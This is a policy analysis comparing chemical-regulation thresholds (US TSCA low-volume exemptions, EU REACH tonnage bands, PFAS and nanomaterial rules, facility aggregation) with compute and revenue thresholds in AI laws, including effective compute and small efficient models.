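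A more serious problem for effective compute is that loss covers only pretraining. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An efficiency factor based on loss alone would hardly reflect o3's better abilities.

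In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data, though it may not hold for the leading closed models. It suggests that about half of recent progress in these models would not show up in their loss. Heim and Koessler cited earlier estimates that improvements after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

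According to Techkoll, METR's capability measures also show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. For OpenAI, an efficiency factor based on capabilities would have grown more evenly than one based on loss, which would have grown slowly until 2026 and then very fast.

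### Effective compute against the four conditions

Effective compute comes closest to meeting the condition of a shared mechanism. More computation and better methods both lower loss, so to that extent one can replace the other. But the abilities that worry lawmakers, such as hacking and designing pathogens, don't all improve at the same rate as loss, and reinforcement learning can raise them without changing loss. Effective compute would therefore miss some of these improvements, just as the dioxin factors would miss some of the harm if they covered only some of the ways a dioxin could hurt someone.

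The additivity condition holds less well. Patel and Han offer some support for treating different improvements as independent. In their small models, adding the effects of better data and better model designs explained 88% of the variation in scores. Davidson's point about scale counts against the condition, because a factor that depends on the size of the run isn't a constant weight. A regulator would need a table of factors for different sizes, and the entries for the largest runs would be extrapolations, since nobody will train a huge model with outdated methods just to measure the difference.

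Measurement at the leading companies isn't independent, because their scaling curves are trade secrets. By contrast, any chemist can measure how much heat methane absorbs. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Companies also have reasons to bias their estimates. A start-up looking for investors benefits from a high efficiency factor, while a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would prefer a low one.

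A regulator could fix some of these problems by keeping a secret test set and measuring every large model's loss on it in bits per byte, which removes the effect of differences in how models split text into tokens. Anyone can already measure open-weight models this way, as Magic did with its rivals' models. The regulator would still need the developers' scaling curves to turn losses into efficiency factors, and would learn the loss only once pretraining was under way. Kaplan notes that developers can forecast a model's strength before then, but such forecasts rest on the same private data.

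AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC or the WHO panel to set official factors. METR and Epoch AI do some of this work, but no law recognizes their estimates. A panel would have to update its factors quickly, because at Epoch AI's middle estimate the efficiency factor grows by a third in a little over three months, while methane's 100-year factor took 25 years to rise by that proportion.

For now, these problems make effective compute a poor unit for a legal threshold. If California had tried to keep its threshold equivalent to 10^26 operations with 2023 methods, Epoch AI's range would put the threshold three years later anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The law would cover Magic's $4 million model at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

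EPA's treatment of dioxins is a better precedent. A law could still use unweighted compute to decide who must report, and require those developers to include their loss on a common test set and an estimate of their efficiency gains. Officials could use the reports when deciding whether to move the threshold, and a bad estimate would not immediately change anyone's duties.

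## Exemptions for small quantities of new chemicals

Any law that covers every new chemical, or every large AI model, will apply to some small producers that lawmakers would rather exempt. In the United States, a company must apply to EPA for an exemption to make a small amount of a new chemical, and EPA can refuse. In the EU, a company making less than 1 tonne a year is exempt without applying. US state AI laws work more like the EU rule, although exemption from their heavier duties depends on a developer's revenue.

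### Full review and the low-volume exemption

Under TSCA, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, its uses and the likely exposures, and includes whatever health and environmental data the company has or can reasonably obtain. Unlike REACH, TSCA does not require a standard set of tests. EPA must make one of five findings about the chemical's risk, and it can then restrict the chemical or demand tests. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that before Congress amended the law in 2016, a company could start production once the 90 days ran out, unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Now the company must wait for a finding, which often takes years, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on EPA's new rules, *Alaska Community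 Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

The federal regulation *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* (eCFR) lets a company that will make no more than that amount (10 tonnes) a year apply for the low-volume exemption instead. EPA has 30 days to review the application, and the company can't start production until EPA approves it.

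EPA may grant the exemption only if it concludes that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk", and it can't order tests or add its own restrictions to reach that conclusion. It must refuse if it has real doubt, if the chemical or something it breaks down into may cause serious harm under the expected conditions, or if it can't resolve a question within 30 days. A refused company can still submit a full notice.

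An applicant can improve its chances of an exemption by accepting tighter limits. EPA normally assumes that the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms. A company that plans to make 500 can ask EPA to assess that amount, but 500 kilograms then becomes its legal limit. The sites, uses and safety controls in the application are also binding, and a company that described a non-volatile liquid generally can't switch to an inhalable powder. The company must pass these limits on to its customers and stop supplying any customer that keeps breaking them. If the application leaves out exposure data, EPA assumes more exposure than even the most exposed person would receive.

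Several companies can hold exemptions for the same chemical, but EPA approves a second low-volume application only if the combined volume would be safe. If combined exposure is the only reason to deny the second application, EPA asks the first holder to certify that it has started production or will start within a year, or else give up its exemption. This makes it harder for a company to block a rival by holding an unused exemption.

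EPA can also revoke an exemption, and the company then has 15 days to object. If EPA rejects the objection and finds that the company did not act in good faith, the company must stop production within seven days. A company that did act in good faith can continue if it files a full notice within 15 days.

### From 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms

EPA created the exemption in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms. EPA (1995) raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms to reduce paperwork for itself and industry and to let lower-risk chemicals reach the market sooner. The European Commission gave similar reasons for raising its thresholds a few years later, but EPA needed less evidence because its staff would still look at each chemical. It didn't have to show that chemicals made in amounts of 5 or 10 tonnes are generally safe.

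The same 1995 rule added a second exemption, with no limit on volume, for chemicals with low releases and exposures. Workers must have adequate protection. A person may take in no more than 1 milligram a year from drinking water, and the concentration in rivers and lakes generally can't exceed 1 part per billion. Consumers must have no skin contact with the chemical and must not breathe it in, except that incinerator emissions may reach an average of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. EPA calculates that average by multiplying the kilograms released each year by 0.00000968, so a plant reaches the limit when it releases about 103 tonnes a year, ten times what the low-volume exemption lets a company make in total.

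These criteria are much closer than tonnage to what EPA cares about, but companies hardly used them. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* counts 35 applications for the low-release exemption up to September 2004 and 7,888 for the low-volume one. The low-volume exemption's ten-year head start can't explain most of the gap. A company knows how much of a chemical it plans to make, but to demonstrate near-zero exposure it has to know what happens in its customers' plants and waste.

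Companies had filed 13,267 low-volume applications by June 2016, compared with 40,151 full notices since 1979, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. Between 2010 and 2015, they filed about 430 low-volume applications a year, or seven for every ten full notices. EPA has since said that low-volume applications make up about 60% of all new-chemical submissions.

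A company can also use the exemption to begin supplying customers while it files a full notice for larger volumes, says Richard Engler, a chemist at the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. Once the full review is complete and production has started, EPA adds the chemical to the TSCA Inventory, its list of existing chemicals, and the exemption's limits no longer apply to anyone. By February 2024, EPA had granted more than 460 exemptions, counting both kinds, for chemicals that were on the Inventory by that date.

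EPA often misses the 30-day deadline. At the end of March 2025 it had 79 low-volume applications waiting, and a dedicated team assessed them all within two months (National Law Review, 2025). Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that EPA was still overrunning both the 30-day and the 90-day periods, with 571 new-chemical submissions of all kinds pending on 1 June 2026. Even a late exemption may be worth having, because full review is slower and usually ends in restrictions. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* (Prero, Culleen et al., 2025) calculates that EPA regulated the chemical in some way in 84% of its decisions in fiscal year 2025.

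### How 600 PFAS got through

By July 2021, about 600 PFAS had low-volume exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Stewardship Program Encourages Voluntary Withdrawal of PFAS LVEs* (2021). If one company had made the full 10,000 kilograms of each, they would have totaled 6,000 tonnes a year. Actual production was probably much lower, but the limit was very generous for chemicals that hardly break down. That limit is about 220 times the 100 pounds at which a factory must report a listed PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory.

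EPA first asked companies to withdraw all their PFAS exemptions voluntarily. In a letter to exemption holders, EPA (2021) noted that companies had withdrawn more than half of 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS after a similar effort in 2016. Eleven months after the new request, companies had withdrawn less than 3% of their PFAS exemptions, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, which pointed out that they faced no consequences for keeping them. By April 2024 they had withdrawn 56, or roughly 9%.

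Earthjustice's *Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions* asked EPA to cancel all of them. In its 2024 rule, EPA said it would consider revocations only case by case, because it had not found that PFAS as a whole fail the unreasonable-risk test. It also mentioned the possible effects on semiconductors, electric vehicles and defence.

EPA was much tougher on new applications. In April 2021 it announced that it expected to deny them, and it then refused all eight that it reviewed. In each case it classed the PFAS or a likely breakdown product as a PBT chemical, though in five it noted uncertainties about this classification. The December 2024 rule made PFAS ineligible for both exemptions, so EPA now rejects such applications on receipt. The definition of PFAS excludes chemicals with only one fluorinated carbon, which are less likely to persist.

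Some commenters objected that PFAS are too varied to treat as one group and that EPA had no evidence of risk for the whole class. EPA agreed that PFAS vary but said it was deciding on procedure, not risk. PFAS are complicated and data on most of them are scarce, so EPA could rarely reach a confident answer in 30 days. This is a good reason to send new PFAS through full review, and also a reason to re-examine the hundreds that EPA had already approved through the 30-day review, which it has been slow to do.

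EPA estimated that a company would pay about $61,000 more for each PFAS that required a full notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA* (2024) reports the office's concern that EPA had not properly assessed the effect on small businesses. EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost 184 small firms less than 1% of their revenue, and two firms more than 3%.

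The rule also requires companies to wait for EPA's approval before making an exempt chemical. Until January 2025, they could start on the 31st day if EPA had not replied.

EPA still reviews applications for other PBT chemicals individually, and refuses an exemption if it expects releases and potentially unreasonable exposures. It thinks most applications will fail, but it wants to be able to approve some, such as one for a chemical that stays inside a closed system for making semiconductors. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA had to exclude every PBT chemical from the exemptions. On 26 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge, so the rule remains in force. The judges wrote that Congress had allowed exemptions for "any new chemical substance" and that EPA could reasonably decline to exclude chemicals that nobody had yet developed. House and Senate committees have drafted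 wider changes to TSCA, but by late June nobody had introduced either draft.

### Below 1 tonne in Europe

A company that makes 800 kilograms of a new chemical a year in the EU doesn't have to register it under REACH, and no authority reviews it. The company decides for itself whether the chemical is hazardous, and if so, it must classify and label it. It must also obey any restrictions on the chemical. In the United States, the company would need EPA's approval to make the same amount.

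At 8 tonnes a year, the European company has to register the chemical and supply at least basic data. The American company may not have that data, but it still needs EPA's approval, whereas the European Chemicals Agency mainly checks that the registration is complete before production starts. The US system therefore covers more new chemicals, but often with less data on each.

The two systems are almost reversed for research. An American company can make small quantities solely for research, meaning no more than the research reasonably needs, without notifying EPA, as long as a qualified person supervises the work and the company warns those exposed about known risks. REACH exempts product and process research from registration for five years, but at 1 tonne or more a company has to notify the European Chemicals Agency, estimate the quantity and list its customers. The company then has to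 wait two weeks, and the agency can impose conditions.

| Exemption | Must the firm apply or notify? | Can an official refuse or add conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| US low-volume, up to 10 tonnes a year | Applies | EPA can refuse; the firm's own limits bind it |
| US research quantities | No | No review beforehand |
| EU, below 1 tonne a year | No | No review beforehand |
| EU product and process research, 1 tonne or more | Notifies | The agency can impose conditions |
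| State AI laws, revenue of $500 million or less | No | No |

The main advantage of requiring an application is that the regulator knows who is using the exemption. When EPA became worried about PFAS, it could count the exemptions, write to the holders and change how it treated later applicants. Under REACH, European officials would have had no list of firms using the exemption for chemicals below 1 tonne. Requiring an application also makes the level of the threshold less important, because officials can refuse a dangerous chemical below it. If firms can use an exemption without telling anybody, the threshold alone determines which quantities are exempt.

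But reviewers can be wrong, and EPA's reviewers approved about 600 PFAS. An application also takes time and money from both the applicant and the reviewer, which is hard to justify if nearly all the exempt cases are harmless.

### Revenue floors in AI law

A developer with $500 million or less in yearly revenue is exempt from the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois without having to apply, and no official first checks what its model can do. The Toxics Release Inventory likewise automatically exempts facilities with fewer than ten employees, however much of a chemical they handle. The EU's AI Act has no revenue floor for its duties on models with systemic risk.

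A revenue floor protects small firms from the fixed costs that led David Sacks to object to the 10^25 threshold. The floor will matter more as computation gets cheaper and smaller developers reach 10^26.

For now, though, a developer that reaches 10^26 operations is not a small business. At the price per operation that Magic paid for its largest run, that much compute would cost about $400 million. A company that can spend that much on one model can afford to write a safety framework, even if it has no sales.

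Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. California counts the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up could release a frontier model well before the heavier duties apply to it. A laboratory funded by investors may have no revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion in 2025, although it had not released a product. A developer that gives its model away may also earn little from it, however many people use it. Anthropic's proposed federal test would cover some of these companies because a developer could also meet it through research spending.

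EPA's regular survey of existing chemicals has a better-designed exemption for small manufacturers. A manufacturer with less than $120 million in yearly sales is generally exempt, but not for a chemical if it makes more than 100,000 pounds of it a year at one site. Only a firm with sales below $12 million is exempt at any volume. A state could copy this by ending the revenue exemption above, say, 10^27 operations.

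None of the compute-based laws has an exemption that a developer must obtain before proceeding. The closest equivalent is the AI Act's procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk. However, a provider can train and release its model while it waits for the Commission's decision, whereas an applicant to EPA can't make the chemical while it waits. The Commission's decision also doesn't limit how the provider may use the model afterwards.

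A state could require developers below the revenue floor to apply for relief from the heavier duties and to describe the planned compute, the training data and who will have access to the model. Those statements would bind the developer, as they do under TSCA. The state should be able to manage the workload. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that about 17 models will pass 10^26 operations in 2026, and most of them will presumably come from companies far above the floor. By comparison, EPA was receiving about 430 low-volume applications a year.

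An exemption would be harder to revoke for an AI model than for a chemical. EPA can order a company to stop making a chemical, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so an exempt developer would have to keep the weights private. EPA's experience with PFAS also suggests giving each exemption an end date. The low-volume exemption has none, so EPA had to ask companies to give up approvals that they had a strong incentive to keep.

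## Nanomaterials and the limits of measuring by mass

An exemption for small quantities makes sense if a kilogram of a substance is about equally harmful in every form a company sells. That is often untrue of nanomaterials, which contain particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An insoluble particle touches living tissue only at its surface, and a gram of very small particles has far more surface than a gram of larger ones.

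### The geometry of a gram

A sphere's surface grows with the square of its diameter and its mass with the cube, so small spheres have more surface for their mass. Wittmaack (2007), in *Dose and Response Metrics in Nanotoxicology*, gives the formula:

surface per gram = 6 ÷ (density × diameter)

Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and sunscreen, has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre in its common rutile form.

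| Diameter of the spheres | Surface of one gram | Particles in one gram |
|---|---|---|
| 2 micrometres | 0.7 square metres | 5.7 × 10^10 |
| 20 nanometres | 71 square metres | 5.7 × 10^16 |

If a powder is made of spheres, reducing their diameter to a hundredth gives the same weight of powder 100 times the surface area and a million times as many particles. A European company could make 800 kilograms of the finer powder a year without registering it, although that amount has as much surface area as 80 tonnes of the coarser powder, a quantity for which REACH requires a chemical safety report.

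### Surface area as a measure of dose

In *Increased Pulmonary Toxicity of Inhaled Ultrafine Particles* (1994), Oberdörster, Ferin and colleagues had rats breathe titanium dioxide dust for six hours a day, five days a week, for 12 weeks. One group breathed particles of about 250 nanometres and another breathed particles of about 20, both at around 23 milligrams per cubic metre, while a control group breathed filtered air. The rats that breathed the finer dust retained less of it by weight, 5.2 milligrams against 6.6. But Oberdörster reported in a companion paper that they had more damage to the lung lining, had the beginnings of scarring, and were worse at clearing other particles from their lungs.

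Morfeld, Bruch and colleagues (2015) report in *Translational toxicology in setting occupational exposure limits for dusts and hazard classification* that the results for the two dusts fit a single curve when plotted against the surface area of the dust left in the lungs, but not against its mass or volume. Several of them worked for companies that make such powders, and they were disputing a strict German dust limit. They also argue that rats are a poor guide to cancer risk in people, because rat lungs respond differently to heavy dust loads and studies of exposed workers have not found more lung cancer. That is a fair objection to setting a human limit from the rat data, but it matters less for choosing the best measure of dose.

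Sager, Kommineni and Castranova (2008), in *Pulmonary response to intratracheal instillation of ultrafine versus fine titanium dioxide*, put the powders directly into rats' windpipes, which is less realistic than inhalation but makes the dose exact. Their fine powder had 2.3 square metres of surface per gram, and their ultrafine powder had 48. It took 10.7 milligrams of the fine powder to cause as much inflammation as 0.26 milligrams of the ultrafine one, a 41-fold difference in potency. When the doses were compared by surface area instead of mass, the difference was only 1.3- to 2-fold. Most other measures showed the same pattern, although one measure of immune-cell activity was still seven or eight times higher for the ultrafine powder after the first day.

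Particle number is an alternative to surface area as a measure of dose. *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response* (Wittmaack, 2006) reanalysed published data on titanium dioxide and carbon, and found that several measures worked quite well but particle number tended to work best. Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2007), in *Concepts of Nanoparticle Dose Metric and Response Metric*, disagreed, but accepted that surface area has to be considered together with a material's chemistry, coating and charge. They expected titanium dioxide and copper, for example, to follow separate dose-response curves.

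Surface area works much less well for comparing different materials. The 1994 experiment included a third dust, a form of silica with 800-nanometre particles. Rats retained only 0.34 milligrams of it, with far less surface area than either titanium dioxide dust, but their lungs were still highly inflamed. *Predictive value of in vitro assays depends on the mechanism of toxicity* describes experiments in which rats received seven kinds of nanoparticle at equal surface-area doses. Zinc and copper oxides caused inflammation at the lowest dose, and cerium and nickel oxides at three times that dose. Titanium dioxide, carbon black and another form of silica caused no significant inflammation even at five times the lowest dose. *Pulmonary toxicity study in rats with three forms of ultrafine-TiO2 particles* (Warheit, Webb and colleagues, 2007) reports that even within one material, ultrafine titanium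 dioxide, rats' responses depended on the particles' surface properties.

A regulator could use surface area to compare particles of different sizes made of the same insoluble, fairly harmless material. But a single threshold in square metres for all nanomaterials would wrongly treat copper oxide and titanium dioxide alike, just as a threshold in tonnes does.

### Nanoforms under REACH

For its first decade, REACH had no separate rules for nanoforms, the nanoscale versions of a substance. A company added up the tonnage of all forms of a substance to find its tonnage band. A company that made 2,000 tonnes of titanium dioxide pigment and 5 tonnes of nanoscale powder was therefore in the top band for both, but could rely on tests of the pigment alone. In March 2017 the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) annulled the agency's demand that companies describe their titanium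 dioxide nanoforms, finding that the law did not require them to do so.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* amended the annexes to close this gap from January 2020. The Commission accepted that, without data specific to nanoforms, nobody could tell whether companies had assessed the risks adequately. A company must now report each nanoform's particle sizes, shape, surface treatment and surface area, and show that its safety data apply to that form. It may group similar nanoforms if it can justify doing so.

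The required tests changed too. In the lowest band, companies generally have to test a nanoform's short-term toxicity by having animals inhale it rather than swallow it. The standard mutation test uses bacteria, whose cell walls can keep some nanoparticles out, so a harmful particle might pass the test. In those cases, companies must use another method, such as a test on mammalian cells.

The four tonnage bands and the 1-tonne entry level did not change. Surface area became a possible measure of dose only in the safety report, where companies must consider which measure is appropriate and should preferably give results in several, including mass.

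The Commission did widen one trigger in the lowest band. Previously, an older substance with widespread uses needed full basic data only if it was predicted to be hazardous. Such a substance now also needs the data if it has an insoluble nanoform. The Commission used insolubility as a stand-in for predicted hazard because computer models of toxicity did not yet work well enough for nanoforms.

A material is a nanoform if at least half of its particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. In a powder with equal numbers of 20-nanometre and 2-micrometre spheres, the small ones make up about a millionth of the weight, but the whole powder is a nanoform. Counting particles detects small ones that add almost nothing to the weight, but it is harder than weighing.

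Companies were slow to comply. The trade site CosmeticOBS reported that by January 2020 ECHA had received nanoform data for 36 substances, although it expected about 300. By then it was illegal to sell unregistered nanoforms that fell within the scope of REACH. Some of the delay was probably not the companies' fault, because validated methods did not yet exist for some of the required tests, according to JD Supra. ECHA gave companies a template for documenting such problems.

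ECHA also found gaps in dossiers that did cover nanoforms. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* ordered companies to supply missing information on a set of titanium dioxide nanoforms that they had registered in 2022. ECHA issued similar orders for a second set of titanium dioxide nanoforms, for synthetic amorphous silica and, in November 2023, for multi-walled carbon nanotubes. These are among the best-known nanomaterials, so the gaps are unlikely to be confined to obscure products, but four decisions are too few to establish how common the gaps are.

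### Lower thresholds and one-off reports

France chose a much lower threshold with a much lighter duty. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year have had to declare its identity, quantity and uses. REACH's entry threshold of 1 tonne is 10,000 times higher. Scaling it down in line with the titanium dioxide example would give 10 kilograms by surface area or 1 gram by particle number, and the French threshold lies between the two.

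The register grew from 3,409 declarations in 2013 to 14,584 in 2015, according to the National Law Review. It now records 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year, according to Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program*, though the number of workers exposed is still unknown. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that manages the register, called for more reliable data and better tracing of products. More fields on the declaration form have since become compulsory.

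In the United States, EPA (2017) required companies to report once on each nanoscale material they already made or processed, and once before making or processing a new one. The rule has no minimum yearly quantity, although small firms are exempt. Companies had to report what they knew or could reasonably find out about production, exposure and health effects, but did not have to run tests. The material must also have "unique and novel properties" because of its size, according to the law firm Taft's *EPA Extends Deadline for Reporting Requirements for Certain Nanoscale Chemicals*. EPA excluded materials in which nanoscale particles make up less than 1% of the weight, so the mixture of equal numbers of spheres would be a nanoform in Europe but not reportable in the United States.

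Workplace safety has the clearest example of a limit that depends on particle size. NIOSH (2014), the US research institute for occupational safety, recommends non-binding limits of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre of air for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for ultrafine. Both limits are still measured by mass, but NIOSH used rat studies to set the ultrafine limit eight times lower.

| Response | Quantity that triggers it | What changed |
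|---|---|---|
| REACH amendment, from 2020 | 1 tonne a year, all forms together | More data on nanoforms; wider trigger for full data at 1 to 10 tonnes |
| French register, from 2013 | 100 grams of nanomaterial a year | New, much lower threshold for a yearly declaration |
| US reporting rule of 2017 | No minimum yearly quantity | One-off report of existing information |
| NIOSH recommendation | 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, instead of 2.4 | Lower advisory limit for ultrafine particles |

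Regulators lowered or dropped the quantity threshold where companies that crossed it had to file a declaration or a report. They kept the threshold unchanged where companies that crossed it had to pay for toxicity tests, and asked for better information from those already above it.

### Small models that match large ones

The closest thing to a nanomaterial in AI is a small model that performs as well as a much larger, older one. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, has 1.8 trillion parameters. In April 2025 the Chinese developer Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 31 billion. The smaller model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and GPT-4 scored 31%, according to data collected by Epoch AI. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the smaller model took about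 7.8 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's total. That is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 exceeds.

The same post compares Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B, which the developer had released only seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better with a tenth of the compute. In a more recent case, from 2026, Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model was not old.

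Broader surveys also find that the compute needed to reach a given score is falling, but their estimates of the speed differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The LessWrong post estimates a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold, but its results for individual score levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models can change the estimate greatly.

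Test scores probably overstate small models' abilities somewhat. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found evidence of a similar problem among downloadable models of all sizes, which trailed the best closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

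### Where the comparison fails

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) reports that a model with 125 million parameters matched one with about a billion at finding relevant documents. The small model was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and the large one on 25 billion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the small model used about six times as much compute as the large one. A threshold based on parameters would rank the large model higher, while a compute threshold would account for the small model's extra training.

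The best-known claim about small models comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which proposed measuring capability per parameter. As *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts, it estimated from a fit to 29 open models that this measure doubled about every 3.3 months. That is about a twelvefold gain in a year, but some of it comes from training small models for longer, which uses more compute and would count toward a compute threshold.

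Shrinking a model, unlike shrinking a particle, also reduces how much factual knowledge it can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual questions. If knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning, newer models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. They gained 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small model can therefore match an older, larger one at reasoning while knowing much less. This gives some protection where a dangerous task depends on obscure facts, but less if the model can search the internet.

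Some of the compute saved in training is spent when people use the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes more compute to run than its larger predecessor because it writes much longer reasoning before it answers. Small models are also often trained on the output of larger ones, whose compute a law could in principle add to the total. Titanium dioxide has no equivalent of either complication. Its particle size determines its surface area per gram, and that relationship is fixed, whereas the efficiency factor that relates a model's compute to its abilities varies by task and grows every year.

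A nanoform can be harmful in ways that its parent substance is not, so decades of experience with the coarse powder may not show that the nanoform is safe. Small AI models, however, mostly reach abilities that large ones already had, and this is the difference that helps regulators most. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which suggests that new abilities will usually appear first in models above the threshold. Officials who test those models would learn of a dangerous ability some months before small models acquired it.

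They could use that warning only if the law let them act on models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such models individually, but officials in California, New York and Illinois can't, so each legislature would have to change its law within perhaps a year. After first defining nanomaterials in October 2011, the EU took more than eight years to require specific data on nanoforms.

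## Whose quantity counts: companies, sites and modified products

Suppose three subsidiaries of the same parent each import 0.9 tonnes of a solvent into the EU in a year. None of them has to register it under REACH, because each is below the 1-tonne threshold. A single company importing the same 2.7 tonnes would have to register the solvent and supply at least basic data. The same amount of solvent reaches workers and rivers in both cases, so lawmakers who set a threshold also have to decide whose tonnes to add together. Compute laws raise a similar question when one company trains a model and another trains it further.

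### Legal entities under REACH

REACH counts tonnage by legal entity. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains that a subsidiary with its own legal personality is a separate manufacturer or importer, so each sister company counts only its own tonnage. A branch office usually has no legal personality, so its tonnage counts toward the head office's total. A company adds up the output of all its plants, however far apart they are.

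This makes the rule easy to check, because an inspector can look up a legal entity in a company register, whereas finding out who controls a group may mean reading shareholder agreements in several countries. But it also makes a firm's duties depend partly on its group's corporate structure, which doesn't affect anyone's exposure.

A company that imports several mixtures adds up the substance in all of them, and if it knows only a range of concentrations, it uses the highest. Some uses don't count, however. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, but 70 tonnes go into medicines, so only the other 50 count. That puts the company in the 10 to 100 tonne band instead of the one above.

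A manufacturer outside the EU has no duties under REACH, so its EU importers normally register. But the manufacturer can appoint an "only representative", a person or company in the EU that registers on the importers' behalf for everything they buy from that manufacturer. If one foreign manufacturer supplied all three sister companies through an only representative, the registration would cover 2.7 tonnes. If each company imported 4 tonnes, the three would each file a registration in the lowest band without a representative. With one, the representative would file a single registration for 12 tonnes, which requires a chemical safety report.

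The representative doesn't add up the tonnage of different manufacturers, even if they belong to the same group. ECHA gives an example in which three foreign manufacturers send a total of 19 tonnes to three importers. Two of the manufacturers appoint the same representative, and the resulting registrations are for 3, 8 and 8 tonnes. All three are in the lowest band, although the total is nearly twice the 10-tonne threshold.

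The period over which a quantity is counted also matters. REACH used to let firms average their tonnage over the three preceding calendar years for older substances that they had made or imported continuously. A firm that made 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 tonnes in successive years had an average of 0.9, just below the one-tonne threshold. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* ended this at the close of 2019 so that old and new substances would follow the same rules. Each calendar year now counts by itself, so the firm would have to register before making 1.5 tonnes. Averaging spares a firm with one unusually busy year from registering, but it also delays registration for a firm that is growing steadily.

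### Facilities and air-pollution sources

The Toxics Release Inventory applies its thresholds to each facility. A facility is the buildings and equipment on one site, or on adjoining sites, that the same person owns, operates or controls. A company that processes 20,000 pounds of a listed chemical at each of two plants in different towns doesn't have to report, even though its total of 40,000 pounds exceeds the 25,000-pound threshold. It would have to report if the plants were on adjoining sites. REACH would count their combined output in both cases, as long as one legal entity owned them. Each rule suits its purpose, since the inventory is meant to inform people about nearby plants, while REACH is meant to identify companies that should know about their substances.

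American air permits use a more complicated unit. Since 1980, EPA has generally treated equipment as one "source" if it belongs to the same broad industry, stands on contiguous or adjacent properties and is under common control. Two plants that could each emit 60 tons of a pollutant a year don't need a major-source permit if they count separately, but they do if they count together, because their combined 120 tons exceeds the usual threshold of 100. EPA said at the time that it wanted the definition to match the common-sense idea of a plant. It left "adjacent" to be defined case by case, and companies and regulators have argued about its meaning ever since.

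The best-known dispute concerned Summit Petroleum, which owned a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells that supplied it, between 500 feet and eight miles away. The plant's potential emissions were just under 100 tons a year, so adding the emissions from even a few wells would make it a major source. EPA added them, arguing that the wells and the plant depended on each other and were therefore adjacent. In 2012 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, rejected this argument by two votes to one and held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance.

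EPA told its regional offices to follow the ruling only in the Sixth Circuit's four states. Another court struck down that instruction in 2014 because it broke EPA's own rules on treating regions alike, and EPA then changed those rules. In 2016, EPA set a clearer test for oil and gas sites, which generally count as adjacent if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment. For other industries, EPA adopted the Sixth Circuit's view in 2019 guidance but didn't set a distance.

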